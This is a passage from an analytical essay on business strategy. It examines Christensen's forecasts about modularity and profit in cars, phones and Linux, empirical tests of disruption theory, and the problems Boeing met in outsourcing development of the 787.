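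General Motors spun off its parts divisions as Delphi in 1999, and Ford did the same with Visteon in 2000. Christensen thought profits would move from final assembly to the stages the two carmakers had given up. He admitted that the big suppliers weren't clearly more profitable than the carmakers yet, but he expected this to change over the next few years.

Instead, Delphi filed for bankruptcy in October 2005 and Visteon in May 2009. Ford took back 23 of Visteon's plants and offices in 2005, and by 2009 General Motors was trying to buy back some of Delphi's operations.

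The bankruptcies are weaker evidence against Christensen than they seem, because both suppliers had unusually high labour costs. WardsAuto's *Life After Spin-off* reported that in some cases they paid their production workers twice what competitors paid. They also depended on their former owners. According to strategy+business, Delphi still got about 65% of its business from General Motors. A sharp fall in General Motors' sales cut Delphi's revenue by about 10% in 2001, when Delphi lost $370 million. John Schnapp argued in the Wall Street Journal that General Motors' history of vertical integration had left spun-off units like Delphi with no chance of survival, as The American Prospect reported. General Motors also went bankrupt, in June 2009, so the suppliers' failure doesn't show that the carmakers had kept the profit.

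Figures for the whole industry are a better test. *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015) cites data on how carmakers and suppliers divided the industry's value between 1984 and 2004. The carmakers' share was fairly stable, between 70% and just over 80%, although they handed much more of the work to suppliers. Computer assemblers lost much of their share over the same period. The data end in the year of Christensen's talk, so they don't cover what happened next. But he thought the new designs had already arrived, and by then little of the value had moved to suppliers.

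### What carmakers called a module

Jacobides and colleagues draw on interviews at nine carmakers and many suppliers, most of them from 1998 to 2003, which let them compare what managers expected at the time with what happened. American and European carmakers had copied the PC industry. They hoped suppliers would design and build large sections of each car, which would cut costs and raise the return on the carmakers' assets. When the researcher Daniel Whitney visited one of the three big American carmakers in 2000, he learned that *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *Design Rules* were required reading for its engineers. Baldwin later recalled that she and her colleagues had worried less about whether the framework fit cars than about suppliers becoming too powerful, as Intel had.

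It didn't fit cars well. A carmaker's "module" was a large subassembly, such as an instrument panel or a front end, that workers could install in one piece. Ulrich's definition requires a module to have a function of its own, and these rarely did. Each carmaker also kept its own specifications, so a supplier couldn't sell the same instrument panel to Ford and Fiat. Suppliers wanted to develop standard parts for several customers, but the carmakers refused.

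Many people at the carmakers had doubts too. Purchasing managers feared that a supplier with a whole module could dictate terms to them, and engineers often duplicated the suppliers' design work because they didn't trust it. Fiat had dropped its modularity strategy by 2001, and Ford disbanded its Modularity Task Force in 2003, a year before Christensen's talk. The carmakers continued to outsource, however. Hyundai made the most progress with modules, but its supplier, Mobis, was so closely tied to it that the two worked almost like one company.

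The law applies only once a product has become modular, and cars hadn't, so the law can still be right even though the forecast was wrong. Christensen inferred that cars were modular from who supplied which parts, but he needed to know whether those parts still depended on each other. Anyone who uses the law to predict profits can make the same mistake.

Many analysts repeated the forecast for electric cars, with battery makers in the role of Intel. *Revisiting Disruption* (MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae, 2024) finds that electric cars are less modular than these analysts expected and that the structure of the industry has changed little. But nearly all its interviewees were from the United States and Europe, so its conclusion is less certain for China.

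### Handsets and Linux

Christensen forecast that phone handsets would become modular, and he advised the two leading makers to sell components to a thousand Chinese assemblers. Motorola should sell its chips, and Nokia its operating system. A listener's notes on the talk, *OSBC2004* (2004), record the same advice. The forecast was about half right. From 2008, many companies, a lot of them Chinese, built phones around other firms' chips and Google's Android operating system. But neither Motorola nor Nokia became the Intel of phones, and Apple made large profits from an integrated phone.

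Nokia's strategy showed that the same law could justify either charging for software or nearly giving it away. When Christensen heard that Nokia would offer its operating system to other manufacturers, he thought its managers were brilliant. Then he heard that they would almost give it away, and he thought they were idiots, because the operating system was where the money was going to be. One of his students persuaded him that they were clever. If the operating system was nearly free, Microsoft couldn't make money by selling one, and Nokia could keep its profit in hardware.

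His forecast for Linux was more accurate. He expected it to spread through web servers and handheld devices, with profits appearing in the layer above it. He didn't expect it to succeed on desktops, where a new operating system has to work with everything people already use. Linux did spread through servers and handheld devices, partly because Android uses its kernel, and Google and Amazon became two of the most profitable companies in the world.

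But this partly described what had already happened. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, who was in Christensen's audience, noted in an essay that Google was already running about 100,000 Linux servers (O'Reilly, 2004). In the same essay, he predicted that companies selling Linux itself would never match Microsoft's revenue or profit unless they found something else to sell. Red Hat, the largest of them, was sold to IBM for $34 billion in 2019 but was always far smaller than Microsoft.

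### Is anything conserved?

Every's *Finding Power* (2020) takes "conservation" literally, comparing power in a value chain to energy in physics, which cannot be created or destroyed. Christensen was more careful. In the version O'Reilly quotes, a chance to earn attractive profits "will usually emerge at an adjacent stage". When a listener asked whether profits would disappear or just go to different companies, Christensen said "very much the latter". He later put it more cautiously, saying he believed that "a lot of money stays in the system".

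Suppose a computer sells for $1,000 and costs $800 to make, counting the costs of every company involved. Of the $200 profit, the assembler gets $150 and the processor maker gets $50. Then computers become interchangeable, and competition cuts the assembler's profit to $10. If only one company can make the processor, it can raise its price by $140, and the total profit is still $200. But if five companies make interchangeable processors, none of them can raise its price. The computer's price falls to $860, buyers keep the $140, and the total profit is $60. The industry would have to sell more than three times as many computers to make up the difference. It might, since cheap PCs greatly enlarged the market, but the new total won't necessarily equal the old one.

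Two of Christensen's examples show competition passing profit to customers. When the small steel mills had only each other to compete with, buyers of reinforcing bars paid less. Discount and established airlines competed for the same passengers until, he said, it was miserable for every airline except Southwest. Neither product had become modular, but makers of modular products can lose profit to customers in the same way.

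O'Reilly compared the yearly revenue of two software companies, Red Hat ($126 million) and Microsoft ($32 billion), and wrote that a huge amount of value "appears to have vaporized". He thought society got that value back through higher productivity and new businesses, which may be true but isn't conservation of profit.

"Adjacent" can also refer to at least two stages. When PCs became interchangeable, profit went to the makers of the processors inside them and of the software that ran on them. The law is therefore more useful for reminding forecasters to check the neighbouring stages than for calculating what those stages will earn.

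### Bottlenecks

The economist David Teece had offered a different explanation in 1986. He argued that if rivals can copy an innovation, the profit often goes to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distributors or a trusted brand. Jacobides and colleagues use the related idea of a bottleneck, a position that lets a firm control something scarce that others in the industry need.

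Both explanations fit Intel and Microsoft, whose products limited what a PC could do and had few substitutes. They lead to different predictions for products that are scarce but good enough, and for products that still need improvement but have many suppliers. Memory chips are an example of the second kind. PC users wanted more memory as well as faster processors, but several companies made interchangeable chips, and Intel left the memory business because it couldn't defend its position there.

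Domain names are an example of the first kind. The internet's system for finding websites by name relied on a free program called BIND, whose maintainer lived on donations and consulting fees. Registering the names, a much simpler job, became a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Network Solutions had almost all of that business because the US government had given it the contract.

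Every's main example also fits the idea of bottlenecks better than Christensen's law. Coca-Cola had a net profit margin of 27%, while its largest bottler had 0.25%. Every attributes the difference to Coca-Cola's integration of flavour and brand, but also says that nobody can improve much on the drink. Christensen argued that a brand stops creating value once a product is more than good enough, so Coca-Cola's brand should have lost its value. Teece's account can explain the brand's continued value, because rivals can make a good cola but can't call it Coca-Cola.

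Carmakers had several bottlenecks of this kind. They were legally responsible for defects and had to certify that each car met regulations, which suppliers didn't want to do. They controlled the brands and dealers, and they owned the designs of most components, so they could threaten to give a supplier's work to someone else. This let them outsource most parts without losing most of the profit. Cars also changed slowly, in cycles of four to six years, so Ford and Fiat had time to change their minds.

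Bottlenecks can be as hard to recognize in advance as overshoot. According to Jacobides and colleagues, the carmakers didn't fully appreciate these advantages until they had started to give them away. But before anyone knows who will profit, an analyst can at least count the companies that make a part and find out how long a buyer would need to switch between them.

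## Tests of disruption theory and its disk drive evidence, 2002–2021

Christensen's forecast about carmakers was wrong, but one forecast is weak evidence about a theory. Other researchers have checked his ideas against well over a hundred companies and dozens of industries. Nearly all of these researchers tested the disruption claim, that established companies lose their markets to newcomers whose products are simpler or cheaper and at first worse. Far fewer tested the architecture claim, that integrated products give way to modular ones after overshoot.

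Either of these two claims could be true without the other, though people often treat them as one theory. Small steel mills took the market for reinforcing bars from much larger companies, although a steel bar has no parts to make modular. IBM made its computers modular in 1964 and stayed the largest company in the industry for more than two decades. In Christensen's account, however, both claims depend on overshoot, so evidence about overshoot matters to both.

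### What experienced disk drive makers did

If existing customers held disk drive makers back, as Christensen argued, the companies with the most existing business should have been the least likely to start making smaller drives. Andrew King and Christopher Tucci tested this in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), using data on 174 organizations, nearly every company that made hard drives between 1976 and 1995. Much of their data came from the same trade publication Christensen had used.

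They looked at the moves to 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives. For each year that a company could have moved to the next size but hadn't, they estimated the probability that it would do so the following year. They measured a company's experience by the number of drives it had sold, giving more weight to recent sales.

More experienced companies were more likely to enter. One standard deviation of extra experience multiplied the odds of entering by about 1.9, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 3.0. A company with a 10% chance of entering in a given year would have had about a 17% chance with that much more experience.

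Christensen's account also suggests that companies at the technical frontier should have been slow to enter the markets for new drives, because they served the most demanding customers. King and Tucci measured how densely each company's best drive stored data and found no clear effect on whether the company entered. But among companies that entered, those with denser drives sold more of the new drives.

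King and Tucci then compared 87 cases in which a company entered a new market with 87 in which it didn't, and estimated what each company would have sold if it had made the other choice. Experience was worth more to companies that entered. King and Tucci concluded that managers had entered the new markets to get this benefit. But they measured sales in drives, not dollars, and small drives sold for less, so a company could have sold more drives and still earned less. They also acknowledged that they could observe only what companies did, not what managers thought.

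These results conflict with Christensen's data less than they appear to, because King and Tucci compared established companies with each other, whereas Christensen compared them with newcomers. A large drive maker could be twice as likely as a small one to introduce a new size and still introduce it two years after the newcomers. King and Tucci also found that established companies were less likely to enter the market for 3.5-inch drives, the size that Seagate developed and then cancelled, than the markets for earlier sizes. So their study is good evidence against Christensen's explanation that existing customers held companies back, but not against his finding that the leaders kept changing.

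Some later research suggests that customers can hold a company back. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), a restatement of the theory, cites a 2015 study by McElheran, which found that market leaders were more likely than other companies to adopt new practices based on information technology, except when the change would impose significant costs on their customers.

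### Three reasons to be early or late

Established companies were slower than newcomers to adopt smaller drives, even if they had the experience to succeed with them. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), Mitsuru Igami tried to separate three possible influences on the established companies' timing.

The first is cannibalization, which happens when a company's new product takes sales from its old one. Suppose a company that sells 5.25-inch drives could earn $8 million a year from a 3.5-inch drive, but would then earn $5 million a year less from the older drives. It would gain only $3 million a year, while a newcomer with no older drives would gain the full $8 million.

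The second influence is preemption, which instead encourages entry. If the established company expects a newcomer to sell 3.5-inch drives anyway, it will lose the $5 million whether or not it enters. Entering therefore leaves it $8 million better off than staying out, and entering early enough may keep the newcomer out. The third influence is cost, since developing the new drive may cost an established company more or less than it would cost a newcomer.

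Igami estimated the size of each influence using data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. He built a model in which companies consider how their own and their rivals' choices will affect future profits, then looked for the costs and benefits that best explained what the companies had done. Such a model lets a researcher remove one influence and calculate how much sooner the established companies would have moved. In a 2013 draft, he reported that cannibalization explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between established companies and newcomers. The established companies were slower despite having strong reasons to preempt their rivals and a substantial cost advantage.

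This supports Christensen's claim that established companies moved later than newcomers even though they could make the new drives. But it also suggests that many of them had a sensible reason to wait. A company that delays a new drive because its old ones still sell well may be making as much money as it can, even if it eventually loses its lead.

However, this kind of model assumes that companies try to maximize profits, so it isn't well suited to detecting managers' mistakes. If a manager wrongly dismissed small drives because existing customers didn't want them, the model might attribute the delay to cannibalization. Cannibalization also doesn't fit easily with Christensen's history, in which the first small drives went into new kinds of computer that couldn't have used the larger drives. Until the small drives improved, they would have taken few sales from the larger ones.

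### Asking experts about 77 cases

Disk drives are an unusual industry, as Christensen himself said. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined 77 examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution* to find out how well the theory fits other industries.

They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each case, such as a historian of meatpacking or the head of medical imaging at a large hospital. To avoid influencing the answers, they didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end of the interview. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured the theory. They checked each case for four elements:

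| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established companies were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements overshot what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Established companies were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Established companies floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks were among the seven cases that fit completely. Of the 70 that didn't, 60 lacked overshoot, which was by far the most common problem. For example, film studios switched to computer animation because drawing by hand cost too much, not because hand-drawn animation was better than audiences needed. An expert on surgery asked what overshoot would even mean in that field: "too little risk of death?" Users of office networks found new uses for faster connections as soon as they became available.

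The 22% figure may be too low, because the survey question was whether products had improved faster than "most customers" could absorb. The theory requires overshoot only among the customers the newcomer serves first, who are often the least demanding. The experts also had to judge what customers needed decades ago, or more than a century ago for meatpacking. On the other hand, Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases to illustrate their theory, so a random sample of industries would probably fit it less well.

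Christensen, McDonald and colleagues describe a reply in which Zuckerman argued that overshoot isn't a core part of disruption theory. He may be right, since a newcomer can win with a cheaper product that established companies have no wish to copy, whether or not their own products were better than customers needed. But the architecture claim depends on overshoot, because Christensen uses it to explain why customers accept standard interfaces.

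### Too many newcomers to beat

King and Baatartogtokh looked for other reasons why established companies had lost. In at least 30% of the cases, a new opportunity had attracted so many newcomers that one of them was likely to find the best business model. Suppose ten established companies each have a 3% chance of leading the next generation of a product, and 70 newcomers each have a 1% chance. A newcomer will lead 70% of the time, even though each established company is three times as likely to lead as each newcomer.

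This could explain part of the pattern in disk drives, where newcomers far outnumbered established companies. But few newcomers tried thin-film heads, perhaps because of the cost. So the number of newcomers probably matters most when many of them can afford to try a new technology, as they could with Christensen's smaller drives.

In at least 40% of the cases, changes in the business had made large companies more efficient than small ones, so only a few companies could survive. For example, local butchers lost their trade when railways began to carry refrigerated beef from huge plants. The butchers had used much the same tools for decades, so they weren't overshooting anyone's needs.

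### Lepore's critique

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore made the best-known attack on disruption theory in her New Yorker article *The Disruption Machine* (2014). Michael Raynor, Christensen's co-author on *The Innovator's Solution*, answered her in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* (2014).

Lepore objected to how Christensen decided which disk drive makers were successful. He counted a company as a success if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any year from 1977 to 1989. She called this definition arbitrary and said that much of the theory depended on it. Raynor replied that every definition of success is arbitrary because all companies fail eventually, and that she hadn't shown that a different threshold would change the results. He was right that she needed to show this. But the definition still counts a newcomer that reached $50 million once and then collapsed, so it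 is better at identifying companies that broke into the market than companies that took it over.

She also pointed out that the divisions that dominated the disk drive industry in 2014 had already led it in the 1980s. If newcomers kept destroying the leaders, these businesses should have disappeared. An industry expert similarly told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate and other established companies had usually responded well to such threats, although Seagate had overlooked 3.5-inch drives and lost its lead for a time.

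Raynor argued that disruption theory doesn't predict that an industry will keep changing leaders. He compared disruption to a wave that can pass through an industry and leave it calm. The disk drive industry may have become calmer, but it also consolidated. Igami and Uetake (2016) report that about a dozen companies merged into three in twenty years. With so few companies left, a lack of new leaders is weak evidence for or against the theory.

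Raynor also argued that a disruption can succeed without bankrupting the established companies, and that the theory is about how newcomers succeed. He and Christensen had made a stronger claim in 2003, when they wrote that disruptors are on a path that will "ultimately crush the incumbents". Lepore was therefore right to treat the survival of established companies as evidence against the theory as they had stated it.

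They disagreed about steel as well. Lepore noted that US Steel was still the largest American steelmaker, so the small mills couldn't have disrupted it. Raynor compared its revenue with that of Nucor, which had started in reinforcing bars:

| Year | US Steel | Nucor |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $3.7 billion (steel only) | $0.755 billion |
| 2012 | $19.3 billion | $19.4 billion |

Nucor's revenue grew by about 13% a year and US Steel's by about 7%. Raynor's figures show that a small newcomer caught up with the industry leader, which survived, but not that it caught up because it followed the path Christensen described. King and Baatartogtokh point out that the old American steelmakers had agreed to expensive pensions and health care while trade laws protected them from foreign competition. As they shrank, fewer workers had to support more retirees. A young company would have had an advantage over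 them even if it had begun with the most expensive steel.

Finally, Lepore argued that the theory couldn't predict anything. She cited the Disruptive Growth Fund, which opened in 2000 and closed in 2002 after poor results, and said Christensen had launched and managed it. Christensen denied doing either. Raynor added that nobody could judge the theory by the fund without knowing which shares it had bought. The fund also opened just before the dot-com crash, so its results are very weak evidence against the theory.

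She thought the theory was circular, because its supporters could say that any company that failed had failed to disrupt itself. Christensen had answered this charge in 2006. He said that when people called a product disruptive only after seeing the outcome, he corrected them, and he offered to apologize if anyone found a case where he had done the same.

### Predicting winners

Raynor accepted that case studies can help develop a theory that deals in probabilities but can't test it, and said that a test requires a statistical study. This is a fair defence of Christensen's method, but it means the histories of disk drives, steel and excavators aren't evidence that the theory can predict outcomes.

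He carried out such a study using the business plans of 48 new ventures that Intel had funded. Researchers who didn't know how the ventures had turned out classified them by two rules. They predicted success for a venture that improved a product in a market Intel already served, and for a disruptive venture if Intel had set up a separate unit to run it. They predicted that all the others would fail. According to Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, these predictions were right significantly more often than chance would explain.

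Raynor then gave six of the plans, with names disguised, to business students at three universities and asked them which ventures had survived. The students then learned the basics of disruption theory and judged six more plans. Raynor reports that the theory improved their accuracy by up to 50%.

These experiments are the best evidence that people can use the theory to make predictions, because the students didn't know the outcomes. But only about five of the 48 ventures (10%) survived, so one or two unusual ventures could have affected the results a lot. All 48 also came from a single company, whose chief executive, Andy Grove, was a well-known admirer of Christensen's work. The experiments also measured whether ventures survived, not whether they took a market from its leaders, a difference that Christensen, McDonald and colleagues acknowledge.

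Christensen's public predictions had mixed results. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower warned that disk drive makers were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as they had ignored earlier sizes. Gary Marks, a vice president at Conner, disagreed in a letter, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Marks was right, as by 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives and the two larger sizes dominated the industry. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and similar medical imaging, but those methods improved so quickly that ultrasound remained a specialized tool.

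Christensen did better in a 2004 book, which made predictions about six industries. He and his co-authors later judged four of the six correct. However, guessing by coin toss would get at least four of six right about a third of the time.

Christensen, McDonald and colleagues summarize a 2011 study by Sood and Tellis, which found that potentially disruptive technologies rarely disrupted established companies. Established companies introduced these technologies as often as newcomers did, and the technologies usually weren't cheaper than what they replaced. Those that were cheaper were more likely to be disruptive, so Christensen may have been right to emphasize price.

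Joshua Gans, Matt Marx and David Hsu proposed a reason why leaders often survive. Most technologies that start out worse than existing products never catch up, as Gans explains on the blog Digitopoly. An established company would annoy its customers by trying each one, whereas a newcomer has little to lose. Once a newcomer shows that a technology works, the established company can cooperate with it, and both avoid the cost of competing. The three researchers studied nearly sixty years of the speech recognition industry. As they expected, companies with disruptive technologies tended to compete with established firms first and cooperate with them later, while companies with other technologies didn't. However, they identified the disruptive technologies in hindsight, so their result doesn't help anyone recognize one early.

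### How the theory changed

By 2018 Christensen and his co-authors had revised the theory to address many of these exceptions. They distinguished newcomers that start with an industry's least demanding customers from those that sell to people who had not bought that kind of product before. The second group includes Sony, with its transistor radio, and the makers of early personal computers. This distinction answers some of the complaints about overshoot, because a person who owns no radio may buy a bad one even if existing radios don't exceed anyone's needs.

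They also said that an innovation is disruptive only in relation to a particular company. The internet helped catalogue retailers make more money from their existing business model, but it threatened retailers that depended on their stores. This makes sense, but it means a forecaster must classify each company separately, which leaves more room for judgement.

They added that disruption may not happen at all in some industries. Cheap hotel chains rarely moved up to compete with luxury ones, because better rooms need better buildings and more staff, and paying for these would erase a cheap chain's cost advantage. They suggested that Airbnb had changed this by serving more demanding guests without adding much cost. The revised theory is more plausible than the version in which disruptors defeat every incumbent, but it predicts less until someone can tell in advance whether an industry is more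 like disk drives or hotels.

Raynor lists the iPhone among the exceptions, since Apple attacked the established phone makers' best customers directly and won.

### The architecture claim

The tests so far provide much less evidence about architecture. King and Tucci recorded whether a drive maker used its drives in its own computers, which is one kind of vertical integration. They found no clear effect on whether it entered the market for a new size, but their estimate is too imprecise to be useful. It's consistent with integrated companies having less than half or more than twice the odds of entering that other companies had. Their measure also doesn't capture whether the drives themselves were modular.

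In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, Christensen writes that large integrated firms led the disk drive industry in its early years. This fits his theory about firms, but those firms were also the main users of disk drives, and before the 1970s few other companies could supply drives.

A direct test of the architecture claim needs three kinds of information about each market tier: how modular the competing products were, whether customers still needed more performance, and which product won. The studies that come closest each lack at least one of them:

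| Study | Recorded architecture | Recorded customers' needs | Recorded who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Tucci, disk drives | No | No | Yes |
| King and Baatartogtokh, 77 cases | No | Yes, from experts' later judgements | Yes |
| Fixson and Park, bicycle drivetrains | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arrieta and colleagues, network equipment | Yes | No | Only which companies survived |

The interviews about the 77 cases still provide some indirect evidence. King and Baatartogtokh had expected overshoot to be common in computing, but their experts thought it was rare there too. The experts said that computer makers often used faster chips to make machines easier for new customers, as Apple did with the Macintosh's graphical interface in 1984. If they were right, customers' excess performance can't have been the main reason personal computers became modular, and Baldwin and Clark's option value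 or the low prices of mass-produced parts would explain the change better. Christensen could reply that typical office workers had more speed than they needed by the 1990s, even if some customers wanted more. To settle this, someone would have to compare when different groups of customers had enough speed with when they switched to modular computers.

The 2018 restatement did little to fill this gap. Its long table of important studies leaves out the 2002 paper in which Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman set out the argument about integration. The table includes *The Innovator's Solution*, but covers the book's ideas about new markets and business models instead of its chapters on architecture.

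If modular products win 70% of the tiers with overshoot and 30% of the tiers with a shortfall, the test would need only about 24 tiers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Disk drives, computers, bicycles and network equipment could supply some of them. But researchers picked several of these industries because their architecture had changed in an interesting way, so a fair sample would also need products whose architecture stayed the same.

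## Boeing's outsourced development of the 787, from 2003

Researchers who tested disruption theory rarely recorded how much a product's parts depended on each other. The Boeing 787 is only one product, but engineers, managers and reporters have described in detail what happened when Boeing divided its design among dozens of companies. James Allworth, who had written a book with Christensen, applied Christensen's theory in *The 787's Problems Run Deeper Than Outsourcing* (2013) and argued that Boeing had made the design modular too soon. Other observers blamed the 787's problems on the outsourcing itself, bad management, financial targets or an untried material.

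### What Boeing changed

Boeing lost market share to Airbus in the late 1990s, and in 2003 it decided to develop a midsize airliner that would use 20% less fuel than existing aircraft of similar size. Such a project typically took six years and cost $10 billion, according to *Application* (Sodhi and Tang, 2012), which updates a 2009 case study by Tang and Joshua Zimmerman. Boeing wanted to finish in four years for $6 billion.

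For its older 737, Boeing outsourced 35–50% of the work, bought parts from thousands of suppliers and spent 30 days on final assembly. For the 787, it outsourced 70%, dealt directly with about 50 partners and planned to join their finished sections in three days. Boeing still did the overall design and final assembly itself. It had usually given suppliers detailed drawings, but it asked the 787 partners to design their own sections.

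Partners in several countries made the fuselage. AIN (2006) described how Global Aeronautica, in South Carolina, would join sections from Kawasaki and Fuji in Japan with others from Italy. Vought would make the rear fuselage nearby, and Spirit would send the nose from Kansas with its landing gear and other systems already installed.

The partners also shared the financial risk. They paid their own development costs, and Boeing would not repay them until it delivered the first aircraft. In return, they kept the rights to their designs and got a larger share of the work. But a partner that had borrowed $200 million at 8% interest would owe about $52 million more in interest after a three-year delay, even if its own section was ready on time. Sodhi and Tang think the contract may have tempted partners to work slowly, because they would not be paid sooner for finishing before the others.

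### A warning from inside Boeing

Two years before Boeing chose this plan, John Hart-Smith, one of its most senior engineers, warned against relying too heavily on suppliers. In *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001), he wrote that when Douglas Aircraft outsourced much of the work on its DC-10 airliner, the suppliers made all the profits while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns.

Hart-Smith thought that ordinary accounting hid the cost of outsourcing. A company that outsources work has to write a more complete specification, transport the parts and station its own inspectors at the supplier. Accountants record these costs as overhead on the work that remains in-house. That work then looks more expensive, so managers outsource more of it.

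He also criticized return on net assets, a company's profit divided by its assets, as a measure of performance. If a company earns $10 million on assets of $100 million, its return is 10%. If it sells half the assets and its profit falls to $7 million, its return rises to 14% even though it earns less.

Hart-Smith still wanted Boeing to buy engines and electronics from specialists, and precise parts from suppliers with better machines. But he wanted the company to define the product and plan the whole assembly before deciding what to outsource. At British Aerospace, for example, one plant had decided to assemble the outer part of a wing before sending it to another plant. The wing was tapered, so the outer part wouldn't slide into the inner part.

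The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reported that the engineers and managers who first heard the paper received it well. Jim Albaugh, who later ran Boeing's airliner business, called it "pretty prescient" in an interview quoted in *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013).

Hart-Smith correctly predicted that Boeing might have to buy suppliers that got into serious trouble. He was less accurate about profits, since several of the 787's partners also lost a lot of money, probably because their contracts made them share the risk. Hart-Smith noted that when Douglas's successor planned an airliner called the MD-12, almost all the potential suppliers wanted to be ordinary subcontractors instead.

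### Why the sections depended on each other

About half of the 787 is composite material, mainly carbon fibre set in plastic. This makes the aircraft lighter but changed how its sections fit together. An aluminium fuselage is made of many panels. Workers can leave some seams and stiffeners unfastened near the end of each barrel, or tube-shaped section, so that they can slightly adjust its circumference at the joint. Boeing's partners on the 787 hardened each barrel as a single piece, with no lengthwise seams to leave open.

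Suppose two such barrels should both be 6 metres wide, but one partner makes its barrel 0.1% too wide and the other makes its 0.1% too narrow. When workers line up the centres, they find a 6 mm step all the way round. Each partner may have considered its own error small, but the error acceptable in one barrel depends on the error in the other.

Aluminium also conducts electricity well, so it can carry the current from a lightning strike safely along an aircraft's skin. Composite conducts less well, and engineers worried that lightning would enter the wing through its fasteners. Since the wing holds fuel, the engineers who designed its joints had to consider lightning and fuel safety as well as strength.

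The electrical systems created more dependencies. On most earlier airliners, hot compressed air from the engines pressurized the cabin and kept ice off the wings. The 787 used electricity for both. *Introducing the 787*, a Boeing presentation (Smith, 2011), gives the main supply as 115 volts at 400 hertz on the 777 and 230 volts at 360–800 hertz on the 787. The 787's frequency varies because its generators turn with the engines, so equipment has to work across the whole range or convert the supply. A team that wanted a more powerful cabin compressor had to check that the generators, wiring and cooling could handle it. Boeing had divided the work largely by sections of the aircraft, but the wiring ran through all of them.

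Boeing believed software would let its partners coordinate. SupplyChainBrain reported that all of them had to use the same design program, Catia, and that they worked on shared models online. CIO Insight's *Boeing* said this modelling allowed Boeing to trust partners to create entire sections. A shared model can show that two parts would overlap, but it can't show that a fuselage barrel's skin will wrinkle during manufacture unless somebody has already modelled the cause.

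### Late and unfinished sections

| | Boeing's plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | August 2007 | December 2009 |
| First delivery | 2008 | 2011 |
| Development cost | $6 billion | $12–18 billion over plan, by a press estimate |

The cost estimate comes from a newspaper report that a forum user reposted as *Boeing outsourcing the 787 cost us between 12-18 billion*, not from Boeing's accounts. The title attributes the whole amount to outsourcing, but the new technology would probably have caused some of the extra cost anyway.

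Partners sent Boeing unfinished sections, and Boeing called the remaining work "traveled work". Doing this work out of order is expensive. If a section arrives without some of its wiring, for example, workers may have to remove finished panels to install it. Boeing also sent its own staff to suppliers around the world to help them catch up.

Some sections didn't fit together, according to a Los Angeles Times column quoted in Columbia Journalism Review. Boeing also ran short of fasteners, a risk that Quality Digest says Boeing had neither anticipated nor managed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Inside Boeing's 787 Factory* describes two faults in parts made by Boeing's Italian partner, Alenia. In 2009 Boeing found wrinkles in the fuselage skin, caused by internal stiffeners that did not meet the specification. The next year it briefly stopped test flights after finding that Alenia had wrongly tightened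 shims, thin pieces that fill gaps, in the horizontal tail. In June 2009 Boeing had also postponed the first flight to strengthen the joint between the wing and the fuselage, which Hart-Smith had called the traditional problem area.

Boeing often learned of problems late. Vought realized that it couldn't coordinate its own suppliers and hired another company to do it, without telling Boeing. Boeing had a computer system to warn it of shortages, but some smaller suppliers didn't enter accurate information on time. Meyer's *Uh... That IS an Outsourcing Problem!* quotes press reports that many partners had passed their design work to even smaller companies.

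The plan to join finished sections in three days also left little slack for late deliveries. Boeing had seven main partners, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing's integration center helps keep the Dreamliner on track*. If each had a 90% chance of delivering on time, independently of the others, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 48%.

### Buying the work back

In December 2008 Boeing opened a centre beside its assembly line to monitor suppliers around the clock. FlightGlobal reported that traveled work later declined, although one of the centre's managers doubted that opening it earlier would have prevented the delay. *Managing a Global Partnership Model* (Kotha and Srikanth, 2013) reports that Boeing also brought some partners' engineers together in one place, took back some of the partners' work and used its bargaining power to make them accept changes.

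In 2009 Boeing bought Vought's South Carolina plant for about $1 billion in cash and credit, but problems with joints continued. In 2020 Boeing found faulty shims and uneven skin at the joint between two sections that the plant had made.

Spirit AeroSystems had been part of Boeing until 2005, and it made fuselages for the 737 as well as the 787's nose. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that Spirit had made, blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that Spirit's faulty rivets could be repaired, and had then left out its bolts. Boeing bought Spirit back in December 2025, while Airbus took over the Spirit sites that made parts for Airbus aircraft. The US Federal Trade Commission has since finalized an order that requires Boeing to sell significant Spirit assets and keep supplying rival makers of military aircraft.

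Boeing says defects from Spirit have fallen by about 60%, but Ryan, in *Boeing Reports Supply Chain Quality Improvements*, dates the drop from the start of extra inspections. If those inspections started before the purchase, ownership can't explain most of the improvement. The purchase has been expensive. CAPA's *Boeing expects negative profit margin for 2026 following Spirit AeroSystems acquisition* describes Spirit's losses on several aircraft, including the 787. According to *Boeing rechnet mit deutlich höheren Kosten für Spirit-Übernahme*, on the German site airliners.de, Boeing's estimate of the cost of the customer contracts it took over has risen by $455 million, or 43%, which implies a new total of about $1.5 billion.

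### Did Boeing modularize too soon?

Allworth argued that a company developing a truly new product can't know in advance how all its parts will affect each other. Its own engineers can respond to a surprise by changing several parts at once, but if separate companies have already signed contracts for those parts, each surprise may require new negotiations and leave one supplier with a large bill. He added that outsourcing needn't cause this problem, citing Apple, which designed its products as a whole and then paid other companies to make them.

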